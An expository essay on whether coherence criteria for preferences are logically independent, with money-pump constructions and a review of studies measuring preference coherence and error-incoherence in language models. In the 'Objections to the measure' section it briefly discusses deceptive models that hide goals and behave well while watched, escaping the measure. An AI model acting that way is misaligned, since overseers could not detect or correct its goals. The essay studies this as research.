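# Logical independence of coherence criteria: transitivity, completeness, invariance, exploitability and stability

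## What is being tested when preferences are called coherent?

Decision theory studies how agents, such as people, firms or computer programs, choose and how they ought to choose. It starts from preferences, which are comparisons of the form "this agent prefers X to Y", and much of it concerns the conditions that preferences must meet to be called coherent. Writers use that word for several conditions. Some mean that the preferences never run in a circle. Others mean that they rank every pair of options, that they don't change when the question is reworded, that no trader can exploit them at the agent's expense, or that they stay the same over time.

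Transitivity, completeness, invariance, resistance to exploitation and stability are different properties, and an agent can have one while lacking another. The differences matter more in practice now that researchers test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for coherence. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) explains why writers on AI safety took up the subject earlier. Expected utility theory describes an agent that picks the option with the best average outcome, weighted by probability. According to the "coherence arguments", an agent whose preferences break the theory's axioms can lose things it values for no gain, which puts some pressure on capable systems to become coherent. AI Impacts adds that this does not prove that advanced AI must be coherent, and that the pressure may be weak.

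### Preference, indifference and preferential gaps

An agent compares three options: a Fabergé egg (A), the agent's long-lost wedding album (B), and the same egg with a dollar bill added (C). The answers to two yes-or-no questions determine the agent's attitude to A and B.

| Does it rank A at least as high as B? | Does it rank B at least as high as A? | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | prefers A |
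| no | yes | prefers B |
| yes | yes | indifferent |
| no | no | preferential gap |

Logicians write A ≽ B for "ranks A at least as high as B", A ≻ B for "prefers A to B" and A ∼ B for "is indifferent between A and B". The preference relation records one such attitude for every pair.

Indifference and a preferential gap look alike from outside, since in both cases the agent lacks a preference. Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, distinguishes them by slightly improving one option. An agent that is indifferent between two options will prefer an improved version of either one to the other. For example, if it is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills, it will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. In Thornley's example of the egg (A) and the album (B), C is the egg plus a dollar. The agent prefers C to A but may still have no preference between C and B. In that case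 it has a preferential gap between A and B and is not indifferent between them.

That last step assumes that the agent's rankings carry over from one pair to the next, and a critic could deny this and still call the attitude indifference. Forcing a decision doesn't distinguish the two attitudes either. The agent will take the egg or the album if it has to, perhaps by tossing a coin, which is consistent with both.

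### The five criteria

Completeness requires that for every two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent, so no pair falls in the bottom row of the table. Economists commonly assume it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) points out that everyday life seldom requires it, because someone who knows she likes one of five objects best has no need to rank the other four. Some gaps in a person's preferences close with more information or thought, but others may never close, as when someone can't say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Whether an agent has gaps also depends on what counts as a preference. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) distinguishes psychological preference, which it is natural to regard as incomplete, from revealed preference, which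 an observer infers from choices. An agent that must choose always reveals a preference, so revealed preferences have no gaps by definition.

Transitivity is a condition on three options at a time. Anyone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, must also rank A at least as high as C. The best-known violation is a cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The encyclopedia describes how a sane person might form such preferences over three boxes, each holding a red, a green and a blue Christmas ornament. The person prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ornament is nicer and the others seem equally good. They prefer box 2 to box 3 for its green ornament alone, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one.

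Transitivity can also fail without a cycle. Suppose a coffee drinker who dislikes sugar is offered 1,000 cups, the first with no sugar and each later cup with one grain more than the one before. She can't taste a single grain, so she is indifferent between neighbouring cups, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Her indifference is therefore not transitive, but if she only ever prefers less sweet cups to sweeter ones, her preferences contain no cycle.

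Completeness and transitivity are both properties of a single preference relation, so anyone with a full record of an agent's preferences could check both without consulting the agent.

Preferences hold between options, but a questioner can only present descriptions of options. Invariance requires that a preference stay the same when someone rewords, relabels or reorders the same options. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, made it a requirement of rational choice that preferences should not reverse with a change of frame. They report in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that people obey this principle when they can easily see that it applies, and often violate it when they can't. To test invariance, the tester must first judge that two texts describe the same option. This is obvious when only the labels are swapped, but it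 may not be when a paraphrase drops a detail or adds a warmer adjective.

Stability means that the preference is the same when someone asks the same question again, in another sample or at another date. Checking it takes at least two records, one from each occasion, and each record may be flawless by itself. Economic models usually assume stability. Instability need not be a fault. A man who no longer wants coffee after a warning from his doctor has unstable preferences in this sense, but there is nothing wrong with his reasoning. A language model's answers vary between samples because the program draws its words partly at random, and they may vary between dates because the developer has changed the model.

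An agent is exploitable if its choices over a series of offers it can foresee lead to an outcome that is worse, by its own preferences, than another it could have had. The textbook case is the money pump, a series of trades that typically returns the agent to its starting point with less money. The definition requires foresight because a loss from unexpected offers may, as Thornley notes, show only that the agent lacked information.

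A preference relation does not determine how an agent handles such a series of offers. It covers only choices between two options with no earlier offers in the same sequence. It does not specify whether an agent at its third offer takes account of what it turned down at its first, so two agents with identical preferences can end up with different options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a rule for choosing, proposed by Petersen in 2023, that makes agents with incomplete preferences invulnerable to money pumps while leaving those preferences incomplete. Exploitability therefore depends on how an agent chooses, and its preferences are only one part of that.

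### How researchers question a language model

The usual method is forced choice. The tester describes two options, labels them "A" and "B", asks which the model would prefer, and tells it to reply with only one letter. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) used 500 short descriptions, including "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Because 500 options make 124,750 pairs, each model was asked about only a selection of them.

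A single answer per pair is weak evidence of a preference, because a second sample may differ. In most of their experiments, Mazeika and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt, then ten more with the two options swapped, for twenty answers per pair. The share of answers that favour an option is its choice probability. Suppose a model picks the kayak nine times out of ten when it is listed first and seven times out of ten when it is listed second. The choice probability is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and the drop from nine to seven is a sign of position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of where it appears in the prompt. The tester needs a rule to turn these frequencies into a preference relation, and the simplest is to count any choice probability above 50% as a preference.

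Position bias can completely determine an answer. Offered $3,000 or a car, OpenAI's GPT-4o replied "A" in both orders, so each option got half the votes. It chose the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as a stand-in for indifference. They support this reading by showing that a utility model fits the rest of the answers much better when they average over both orders. Averaging removes the bias from the score, but a score of 50% fits a preferential gap just as well as it fits indifference. Telling the two apart would take a much smaller change than several thousand dollars, such as raising the offer from $3,000 to $3,010.

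A model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't report that two options are incomparable, so the format produces part of any completeness the test finds. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that developers impose the same restriction on people when they collect preference data to align AI systems.

### Rankings and ordinal utility

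Reports on these tests often state their results in terms of a utility function, which assigns each option a number so that a higher number always means the option is preferred. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive.

Any assignment of numbers to options produces a complete and transitive ranking, because of any two numbers one is larger or they are equal, and "at least as large as" is transitive. Conversely, any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options can be produced by such an assignment. Each option X can be given a score u(X), the number of options Y for which X ≽ Y, counting X itself. If the agent prefers X to Y, then by transitivity every option that counts towards Y's score also counts towards X's. X counts towards its own score but not towards Y's, so u(X) is larger. If the agent is indifferent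 between X and Y, transitivity makes the two scores equal. Completeness guarantees that no other case arises. For example, an agent that prefers A to both B and C, and is indifferent between B and C, gets the scores 3, 2 and 2.

Such a function is called ordinal because only the order of its values has meaning. The scores 900, 1 and 1 would describe the same agent. Saying that a system "has a utility function" in this sense therefore adds nothing to saying that its preferences are complete and transitive. The order might still change if the options were reworded or the system were asked again next month. Expected utility is a stronger notion. It covers gambles as well as sure outcomes, and it needs two further axioms, continuity and independence. The independence axiom is unrelated to logical independence.

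### What logical independence means

Two criteria are logically independent when knowing whether an agent meets one never settles whether it meets the other. Hypothetical agents are enough to show this. For example, "every agent with complete preferences has transitive preferences" is a claim about all possible agents, so one hypothetical agent with complete but cyclic preferences refutes it. Five criteria give twenty claims of this form, since each might be thought to guarantee any of the other four. One counterexample is enough to refute each claim, and a well-chosen one may refute several.

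Showing that one condition follows from another requires a proof, since examples can't establish it. For instance, we can prove that transitivity rules out cycles. Suppose an agent with transitive preferences prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. By transitivity, the first two preferences imply that it ranks A at least as high as C, which contradicts its preference for C over A. The converse is false, because the coffee drinker's preferences have no cycles but are not transitive. Finding no cycles in a model's answers therefore does not show that its preferences are transitive.

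Logically independent properties can still be correlated in practice. Shoe size and reading ability, for example, rise together among primary school children. Only measurement can show whether language models that do well on one coherence criterion also do well on the others.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more coherent, with more decisive answers and fewer cycles. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that on the hardest questions the failures of larger models tend to be less coherent, though they call this trend noisy. Both findings can be right because the two studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues compared a model's answers about many pairs of outcomes, where no answer counts as correct. Hägele and colleagues set tasks that mostly have a correct answer and calculated error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that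 comes from variance between samples rather than consistent bias. A model may therefore rank hundreds of outcomes without a cycle and still give a different wrong answer each time it is asked the same hard exam question.

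## Are the five criteria logically independent?

The five criteria are logically independent under their stated definitions. Five agents show this, each failing a different criterion and meeting the other four. Independence is simplest to show for completeness and transitivity.

### Completeness and transitivity

Preferences can be complete or incomplete, and transitive or not. Three options are enough to produce each of the four combinations. In the table, A+ is A with a small improvement, such as an extra dollar.

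| | Transitive | Not transitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete** | A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ≻ C | A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A |
| **Incomplete** | A+ ≻ A, gaps between B and both others | A ≻ B, B ≻ C, gap between A and C |

Transitivity applies only when an agent ranks one option at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third. The agent that prefers A+ to A ranks nothing else, so it can't violate transitivity. The agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also rank A at least as high as C to be transitive. It doesn't rank A against C, so it violates both transitivity and completeness.

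Acyclicity, the absence of cycles, requires less than transitivity, as the coffee drinker with her 1,000 cups showed. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) lists the two ways complete preferences over three options can be acyclic without being transitive. An agent may prefer A to B and B to C but be indifferent between C and A, or it may prefer A to B but be indifferent between B and C and between C and A.

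Both patterns must involve indifference. Suppose an agent prefers one option to the other in every pair, and it prefers A to B and B to C. It must then prefer either A to C or C to A. Preferring C to A would complete a cycle, so an agent without cycles prefers A to C, as transitivity requires. Finding no cycles in a language model's answers therefore shows transitivity if every pair came out as a preference, but not if some pairs scored 50% and count as indifference.

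Thornley argues that this confusion led to the claim that agents must maximise expected utility or be open to exploitation, which he traces to a 2007 paper by Omohundro. In his view, Omohundro overlooked completeness, and so mistook acyclicity for transitivity and assumed that any transitive relation ranks every pair.

Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial ranking has a complete extension that reverses none of its judgments, so completeness can seem easy to add to transitivity. With finitely many options, one can build the extension by choosing an unranked pair, putting X above Y, adding every ranking that transitivity then requires, and repeating until no unranked pair remains. A new ranking could conflict with an old one only if a chain of rankings already put Y above X, but then transitivity would already have ranked the pair.

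The agent that prefers A+ to A has three such extensions, with B at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. The theorem guarantees that these complete rankings exist, but the agent doesn't hold any of them. If it broke ties by a fixed habit, a forced-choice test would record one of the three and wouldn't reveal that the agent's preferences are incomplete.

Suzumura later showed that preferences can be completed in this way, with every indifference also kept, exactly when no chain of "at least as high as" leads from an option back to itself through a strict preference. Gustafsson calls this condition strong acyclicity. The agent in the bottom right of the table meets this condition and becomes transitive by adding a preference for A over C. The coffee drinker does not meet it, because she is indifferent between each cup and the next but prefers the first to the last. She can become transitive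 only by giving up one of these judgments.

### What counts as exploitation

Exploitability needs a sharper definition before we can test agents for it. If an agent counted as exploited whenever it preferred another available outcome to the one it got, cyclic agents would fail without any trading. Levy points out in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that a person with cyclic preferences will prefer some alternative to whatever he chooses. A single choice from A, B and C would therefore count as exploitation. For agents whose ranking changes with the wording or the date, it is also unclear which ranking should decide what is worse.

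*Money-Pump Arguments* has a narrower test that avoids both problems. An agent is exploited if it knows what offers are coming and still ends up with a poorer version of something it could have kept for nothing by refusing them all. The poorer version is the same thing with less money or less of something else the agent cares about. Every ranking used here places A with a dollar less below A.

Gustafsson considers a broader test, which an agent fails if some plan would have given it the better version. He rejects it because a seller may have to give up something valuable to collect the payment, and because even an agent with faultless preferences would fail the test in some endless series of offers.

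### Five agents

Each agent has definite preferences in fresh choices, knows every offer in advance, and may refuse any offer. Four of the agents also follow a rule for series of offers.

The cyclic agent fails transitivity. Gustafsson retells an example from 1955 in which a professor compares three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The professor prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but C to A for the money. A dean who charges $20 a swap can move him from A to C to B and back to A, leaving him $60 poorer. Suppose the agent has these preferences at every date and however the contracts are worded, and that small fees never change its choice between two different contracts.

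An agent with cyclic preferences can avoid exploitation by following a plan. At the start it lists every outcome it could reach, then removes any outcome if it prefers another one both to that outcome and to everything that outcome beats. At least one outcome always remains, and the agent chooses one of these and sticks to it. Contract A beats "A with $60 less" and everything that "A with $60 less" beats, so the agent removes the poorer version whenever A is on the list. When there are only two options, the procedure leaves the one the agent prefers, so new choices between pairs still reveal the cycle. *Money Pump with Foresight* agrees that a resolute chooser, one who adopts a plan and keeps to it, cannot be exploited.

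The agent with a gap fails completeness because it prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. It could lose a dollar by swapping A+ for B and then B for A, since neither swap goes against its preferences. To avoid this, it follows the rule Thornley proposes and never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+, it refuses A and keeps B. The rule doesn't affect a choice between A and B if the agent hasn't turned down A+, so the gap remains.

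The wording-sensitive agent fails invariance. It ranks the options A, B, C when the questioner describes them by what they save, and C, B, A when the questioner describes them by what they cost. Both rankings are complete and transitive, and the same words get the same answer on any date. A seller who chooses the words can profit from this in three ways:

- The seller describes costs and trades C for the agent's A, then describes savings and charges a dollar for A.
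- The seller charges the dollar on the way out, for C, and then lets the agent have A back for nothing.
- The seller begins with savings and announces a switch to costs. The agent foresees that it will then swap A for C, which it now ranks last, and pays a dollar to be left alone with A.

A rule against paying to return to something the agent has given up would stop only the first of these. The agent therefore needs a broader rule: refuse any deal that would leave it with something it holds or has held, and with less money than it had at that time. An agent that starts with A can't end up with A and a dollar less unless it accepts such a deal. This is true whatever the agent prefers, so the rule protects any agent that follows it.

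The changeable agent fails stability. Its ranking is complete and transitive but changes each day, on a timetable that it knows. On any one day, rewording a question does not change its preferences. A seller can use the daily changes in the same way as changes of wording, but the same rule protects the agent. Without a rule, it would resemble the agents in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, where Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that anyone who foresees a reversal in their own preferences is open to a money pump. However, the reversals they study come from learning a fact, not from the passing of a day.

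The gambler is exploitable but meets the other four criteria. It values each gamble at its average winnings, plus $1 million if the gamble is sure to pay something. Because every gamble gets a number, the ranking is complete and transitive, and it doesn't depend on wording or date. The gambler prefers a certain $1 million, which it values at $2 million, to an even chance of $3 million, which it values at $1.5 million. But it prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million, valued at $1 million, to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, valued at about $0.67 million.

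These preferences violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that a person who prefers one gamble to another still prefer it after the same chance of a third outcome is mixed into both. Here the third outcome is winning nothing, and mixing in a one-in-three chance of it reverses the preference.

Suppose the gambler holds a ticket that gives it a coin toss for $3 million if a die shows one to four, and nothing otherwise. A seller announces two offers:

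1. Before the roll, the gambler may pay a dollar to make the seller go away.
2. If it doesn't pay and the die shows one to four, the seller will offer a certain $1 million in place of the coin toss.

The gambler knows that it would accept the million, so refusing to pay amounts to holding a two-in-three chance of $1 million. It ranks that chance below its present ticket less a dollar, so it pays. If it had refused both offers, it would have kept the same ticket without paying, so it ends up a dollar poorer than it could have been, however the die and the coin fall.

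Gustafsson constructs this series of offers for any agent that breaks the axiom in this way, so the result doesn't depend on the size of the bonus. Elga and Gustafsson reach a similar conclusion for people who dislike vague odds. Such a person prefers a $100 bet on heads to one on drawing a red ball from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls, and also prefers a bet on tails to a bet on black.

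Now the person expects to learn whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, the bets on heads and on red pay the same, so the preference for heads over red disappears, as does the preference for tails over black. If they don't match, heads pays exactly when black does, and red pays exactly when tails does. A person who still prefers heads to red must then prefer black to tails, which reverses the original preference for tails over black. A person who no longer prefers heads to red loses that preference whichever answer comes. Either way, the person can foresee losing one of the current preferences, which makes a money pump possible. The argument assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, and that people ignore possibilities they know to be ruled out.

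### The result

| Agent | Complete | Transitive | Invariant | Stable | Unexploitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic, with a plan | yes | **no** | yes | yes | yes |
| With a gap, and a rule about options turned down | **no** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Wording-sensitive, with a rule about past holdings | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
| Changeable, with the same rule | yes | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
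| Gambler, following its ranking step by step | yes | yes | yes | yes | **no** |

Each agent in the table fails exactly one criterion, and each fails a different one. So no criterion follows from any other, or even from the other four combined. Each agent is a counterexample to four of the twenty claims that one criterion guarantees another.

All 32 combinations of "yes" and "no" on the five criteria are possible. To construct an agent for each, we can start with any of the four combinations of completeness and transitivity. We then choose whether the agent's preferences reverse under a second wording, which settles invariance, and whether they reverse on alternate days, which settles stability. Finally, we make the agent unexploitable with the rule about past holdings, or exploitable with a bad habit, such as paying a dollar whenever a seller announces more than one offer. This gives 4 ×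 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 agents. The paper *On money pumps* (2001) reports a related result, that behaviour satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions can still be invulnerable to money pumps.

### If only present preferences may guide a choice

The first four agents in the table are safe because what they held, planned or turned down earlier affects how they respond to later offers. Gustafsson assumes that this can't be rational. Under his principle of decision-tree separability, what is rational at any point depends only on the options still available. On this view, a professor who has kept A through several offers and now faces a last choice between A and C must take C because he prefers it.

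The plan is then useless, and a strict cycle does make an agent exploitable. Suppose the dean announces three offers to the professor with contract A. The professor may pay $20 to keep A and end the matter. If he doesn't pay, the dean will offer B in exchange for A, and if he refuses that, C in exchange for A. The professor reasons backwards:

1. At the last offer he would take C, since he prefers it to A.
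2. Refusing B therefore means getting C, and he prefers B to C, so he would take B.
3. Refusing to pay therefore means getting B, and he prefers A with $20 less to B, so he pays.

He has now paid for a contract he could have kept for nothing. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) aims to improve on an earlier pump that also works against people with foresight. The earlier pump relied on the implausible assumption that people who have chosen irrationally still trust themselves to choose rationally later. The dean's three offers don't need this assumption, because each choice that the reasoning recommends ends the series.

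Under separability, then, being unexploitable guarantees having no cycles, but it doesn't guarantee transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between C and A might keep A at the last offer, and the dean's scheme would fail. To exploit such agents, Gustafsson needs an additional assumption, for example that if an agent is indifferent between two things, making one slightly worse always makes it prefer the other. The agent with a gap in its preferences is also harder to exploit, since it may take either option when it has no preference. Exploiting it takes a longer series of offers and more assumptions about caution. Wording-sensitive and changeable agents are easy to exploit if they foresee a strict reversal of their preferences, because they will pay to prevent their own next choice.

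So with these additions, separability makes up to four of the twenty claims true, namely that being unexploitable guarantees completeness, transitivity, invariance or stability. The other sixteen remain false. The gambler already chooses by its present ranking at every step, so it still shows that the other criteria don't prevent exploitation. The claims that relate completeness, transitivity, invariance and stability to one another don't involve series of offers.

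*On money pumps* is consistent with this, since it recovers the standard assumptions only by adding conditions. It combines two of them with a requirement it calls maximal opportunism to derive choice according to a single ranking.

### How testers count answers and options

Separating transitivity from invariance also depends on how a tester combines answers. Suppose a tester asks the wording-sensitive agent to compare A with B and B with C in terms of savings, but A with C in terms of costs. The agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. These answers form a cycle, although the agent's ranking is transitive within each wording.

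Asking every question in every wording and counting the majority doesn't solve the problem. With three wordings, an agent might give these rankings:

| Wording | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Savings | A, B, C |
| Costs | B, C, A |
| Jobs | C, A, B |

A beats B in two of three wordings, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. Gustafsson describes the same pattern for a "dedicated democrat" who prefers whatever most people prefer, and cites Condorcet's 1785 work on majority voting.

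Two wordings can't produce a strict cycle in this way, because a majority of two requires both rankings to agree, and the preferences that two transitive rankings share can't form a cycle. But pooling two wordings can still hide an agent's preferences. The wording-sensitive agent's two rankings are opposites, so in the pooled data it chooses each option in a pair 50% of the time and looks indifferent, though it has a definite preference in every choice. To measure transitivity, a tester therefore has to look for cycles within one wording and, for the same reason, within one date.

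The way a tester counts options can also make a violation disappear. In another of Gustafsson's examples, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences appear to form a cycle. However, staying at home may feel cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome. If staying at home counts as a different option in each case, the preferences need not form a cycle. Counting options this way would also remove the wording-sensitive agent's violation, because "A described by its savings" and "A described by its costs" could count as two options that the agent may rank differently.

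If anyone may split options at will, no agent violates any of the criteria. Gustafsson therefore proposes to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. On this principle, staying at home out of cowardice can count as a different outcome from staying at home without cowardice. A rewording that leaves the outcome unchanged should not count as creating a new one, so the wording-sensitive agent still violates invariance. The principle makes the criteria depend on a prior judgment about what an agent may reasonably care about, and people can disagree about that.

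Completeness depends on definitions in a similar way. For revealed preferences, which have no gaps by definition, it follows trivially from every other criterion.

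## How can choices follow a transitive pattern and still vary between samples?

The professor with cyclic preferences always takes the full professorship over the associate one, but language models seldom make the same choice every time. A model asked the same question ten times may pick A seven times and B three times, and the original definition of transitivity doesn't cover percentages. Psychologists had the same problem with human subjects, and over the past 70 years they have restated transitivity as a condition on choice probabilities. An agent that meets this condition follows one ranking overall but can still give different answers from one sample to the next.

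### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Let P(A, B) be the probability that an agent picks A over B. Two versions of the condition are common, and both apply when P(A, B) and P(B, C) are each at least one half.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires that P(A, C) is also at least one half.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires that P(A, C) is at least as large as the larger of P(A, B) and P(B, C).

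The strong version implies the weak one. The weak version holds exactly when an ordinal utility function fits the majority choices, with a 50% split counting as indifference (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*).

Suppose a model picks A over B 55% of the time, B over C 55% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. Both versions hold. A tester who asks each question only once may still record a cycle, and there are two ways for this to happen:

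- A over B, B over C and C over A, with probability 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.121
- B over A, C over B and A over C, with probability 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.1215

The two possible cycles have a combined probability of about 24%. Three coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight equally likely results are cycles. So checking one answer per pair for cycles hardly distinguishes this model from one with no ranking.

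An agent with the same ranking but firmer choices, say 95%, 95% and 99%, would produce a cycle only about 1% of the time. So the number of cycles in single answers depends at least as much on how decisive an agent is as on whether its preferences are transitive.

More samples make the majority vote more reliable, but close choices need many of them. When A has a 55% chance of being chosen, B still gets more votes about a quarter of the time with 20 answers per pair, the number Mazeika and colleagues usually collected. With 1,000 answers, this happens less than once in a thousand tries.

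### Scores with noise

Researchers usually explain such percentages by assuming that each option has a fixed score and that each comparison is noisy. In the Bradley-Terry model, every option has a positive strength, and the probability of picking A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If A, B and C have strengths of 121, 99 and 81, the model picks A over B 55% of the time, B over C 55% and A over C 59.9%, which nearly matches the example above.

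This model always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. The odds of A against C equal the odds of A against B multiplied by the odds of B against C. If both of the multiplied odds are at least 1, their product is at least as large as either.

The Thurstone model, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927, gives each option an average value and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the value varies. At each comparison the agent draws a value for each option from a bell curve and picks the option with the higher draw. The probability of picking A over B is

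P(A, B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

where μ is the average, σ the standard deviation, and Φ(x) the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a model of this type to their forced-choice answers.

If all options have the same standard deviation, the probability depends only on the gap between the averages. The gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, so strong stochastic transitivity holds again. It can fail when the standard deviations are unequal, for example when A, B and C have averages of 1.1, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 10, 0.1 and 0.1.

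| Choice | Gap between averages | Combined standard deviation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.1 | 10.0 | 50.4% |
| B over C | 1.0 | 0.14 | almost 100% |
| A over C | 1.1 | 10.0 | 54.4% |

A might be a restaurant whose meals are the best on average but range from superb to dreadful, while B and C are chains that always serve the same meals, and B's are better than C's. The diner nearly always picks B over C but picks A over C only slightly more than half the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which would require the diner to pick A over C almost every time. Weak stochastic transitivity always holds in this model, because with independent bell-curve noise the option with the higher average is picked at least half the time. So a failure of strong stochastic transitivity is not enough to show that an agent lacks a single ranking.

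### Error-incoherence

A choice probability describes how answers vary, regardless of whether they are correct. Error-incoherence describes mistakes, so it requires questions with a known target. Hägele and colleagues use the standard statistical decomposition error = bias² + variance, where bias is the distance between the average answer and the target, and variance is the spread of the answers around their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error.

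Suppose the right answer to a question is 20. One program always answers 23, so its bias is 3, its variance is 0 and its error is 9. Another answers 19 half the time and 21 the other half. Its average answer is 20, so its bias is 0, and its variance and error are both 1. The second program is far more accurate, but its error-incoherence is 1, while the first program's is 0.

Letters on a multiple-choice test have no average in this sense. Hägele and colleagues therefore treat each answer as a set of probabilities over the options and use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two such sets are. They define bias as the distance from the right answer to a central answer, the geometric mean of the samples, and variance as the average distance from that central answer to the individual answers. They report similar results with two other ways of splitting the error.

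Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, worked out what this amounts to when each sample is a single letter. Let g be the share of samples with the right answer and m the share with the most common answer. The score is then roughly (1 − m) / (1 − g). A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has m = 1 and g = 0, so it scores 0. A model that is right 99 times out of 100 has m = g = 0.99, so it scores about 1. They also ran the original study's code on invented sets of nine answers to a question with three options:

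| Pattern of answers | Right answers | First wrong option | Second wrong option | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always right | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Nearly always wrong in the same way | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Right slightly more often than either wrong option | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 |
| Evenly divided | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 |

The model in the top row is nearly always right but gets the worst possible score, slightly worse than the model in the bottom row, which answers as if at random. For a whole set of questions, the score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. Lower scores are better, so a weak model benefits from questions it always gets wrong in the same way, and a stronger model that solves them loses that advantage. Larger models can therefore get worse scores even if they change their answers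 less often. Graham and colleagues report that four other measures of consistency improve with size on the same kind of data.

### What the Hot Mess experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, whose members differ in size but share a design. The tasks included two multiple-choice tests, GPQA for advanced science and MMLU for general knowledge. They also included SWE-bench, in which a model repairs software and automatic tests check the result. Other questions measured attitudes relevant to AI safety. The researchers usually collected at least 30 samples per question.

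Their most robust result is that error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on every task when they grouped questions by how much reasoning the model wrote before answering. Harder questions also draw longer reasoning, so difficulty might explain the increase. To check this, they split each question's samples at the median length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but nearly the same accuracy.

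Difficulty can't explain that gap, because both halves contain the same questions. But the questions might still produce it, whatever model answers them. There may be short arguments for only one or two of the options but long arguments for almost any of them, so longer samples would spread over more answers.

The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest ones variance fell more slowly with size than bias did. Variance also fell more slowly than bias in an artificial task, in which the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. With increasing size, these models improved faster at learning the right target than at moving steadily towards it.

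Hägele and colleagues also found two ways to lower the score. When they averaged o4-mini's 320 answers to each GPQA question in groups, variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias did not change. A larger reasoning budget lowered the score slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging works for exam questions but seldom for actions in the world, because an agent that has deleted a file can't go back and try again.

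### Objections to the measure

Critics attacked the measure in online discussions soon after the study appeared. One objection was that dividing by the total error hides how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of 99.9%, but the critics said this did not show that it would avoid pursuing harmful goals. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replied that the measure describes what failures look like when they occur. He also said he would prefer such a model, because any wrong goal it pursued would be unlikely to stay the same across copies of the model or over time.

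Critics also argued that a rock, or a broken program that prints the same answer to everything, counts as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the program, but said a rock has no score until someone specifies a target and a way to compare the rock's behavior with that target.

Another objection was that the study leaves out deceptive models, which hide goals of their own. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would show up as bias, since it would cause the same unwanted outcome each time. This is true only if the outcome occurs during the test, and a model that behaves well while someone is watching makes no such errors to classify.

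Variation can also be the best policy. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. These moves would look like noise if measured against a fixed target.

Much of the dispute came from the word "incoherence", which many readers took to mean a lack of consistent goals. One author agreed that the name had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more exact. The blog post by Hägele and colleagues now calls the measure "error incoherence" and reports an inconsistent relationship between it and model intelligence. But the post's formula still reads "Incoherence = Variance / Error", and its opening summary still describes failures as "increasingly dominated by incoherence".

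Error-incoherence does not measure transitivity, as an agent with cyclic preferences shows. Suppose the agent always picks A over B, B over C and C over A. If the right answers follow the ranking A, B, C, it gets two of the three comparisons right and always makes the same mistake on the other. Its variance is 0, so its error-incoherence is also 0, the best possible score. Yet it violates weak stochastic transitivity as badly as any agent can, and more samples would show the same cycle.

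### Mixtures of rankings

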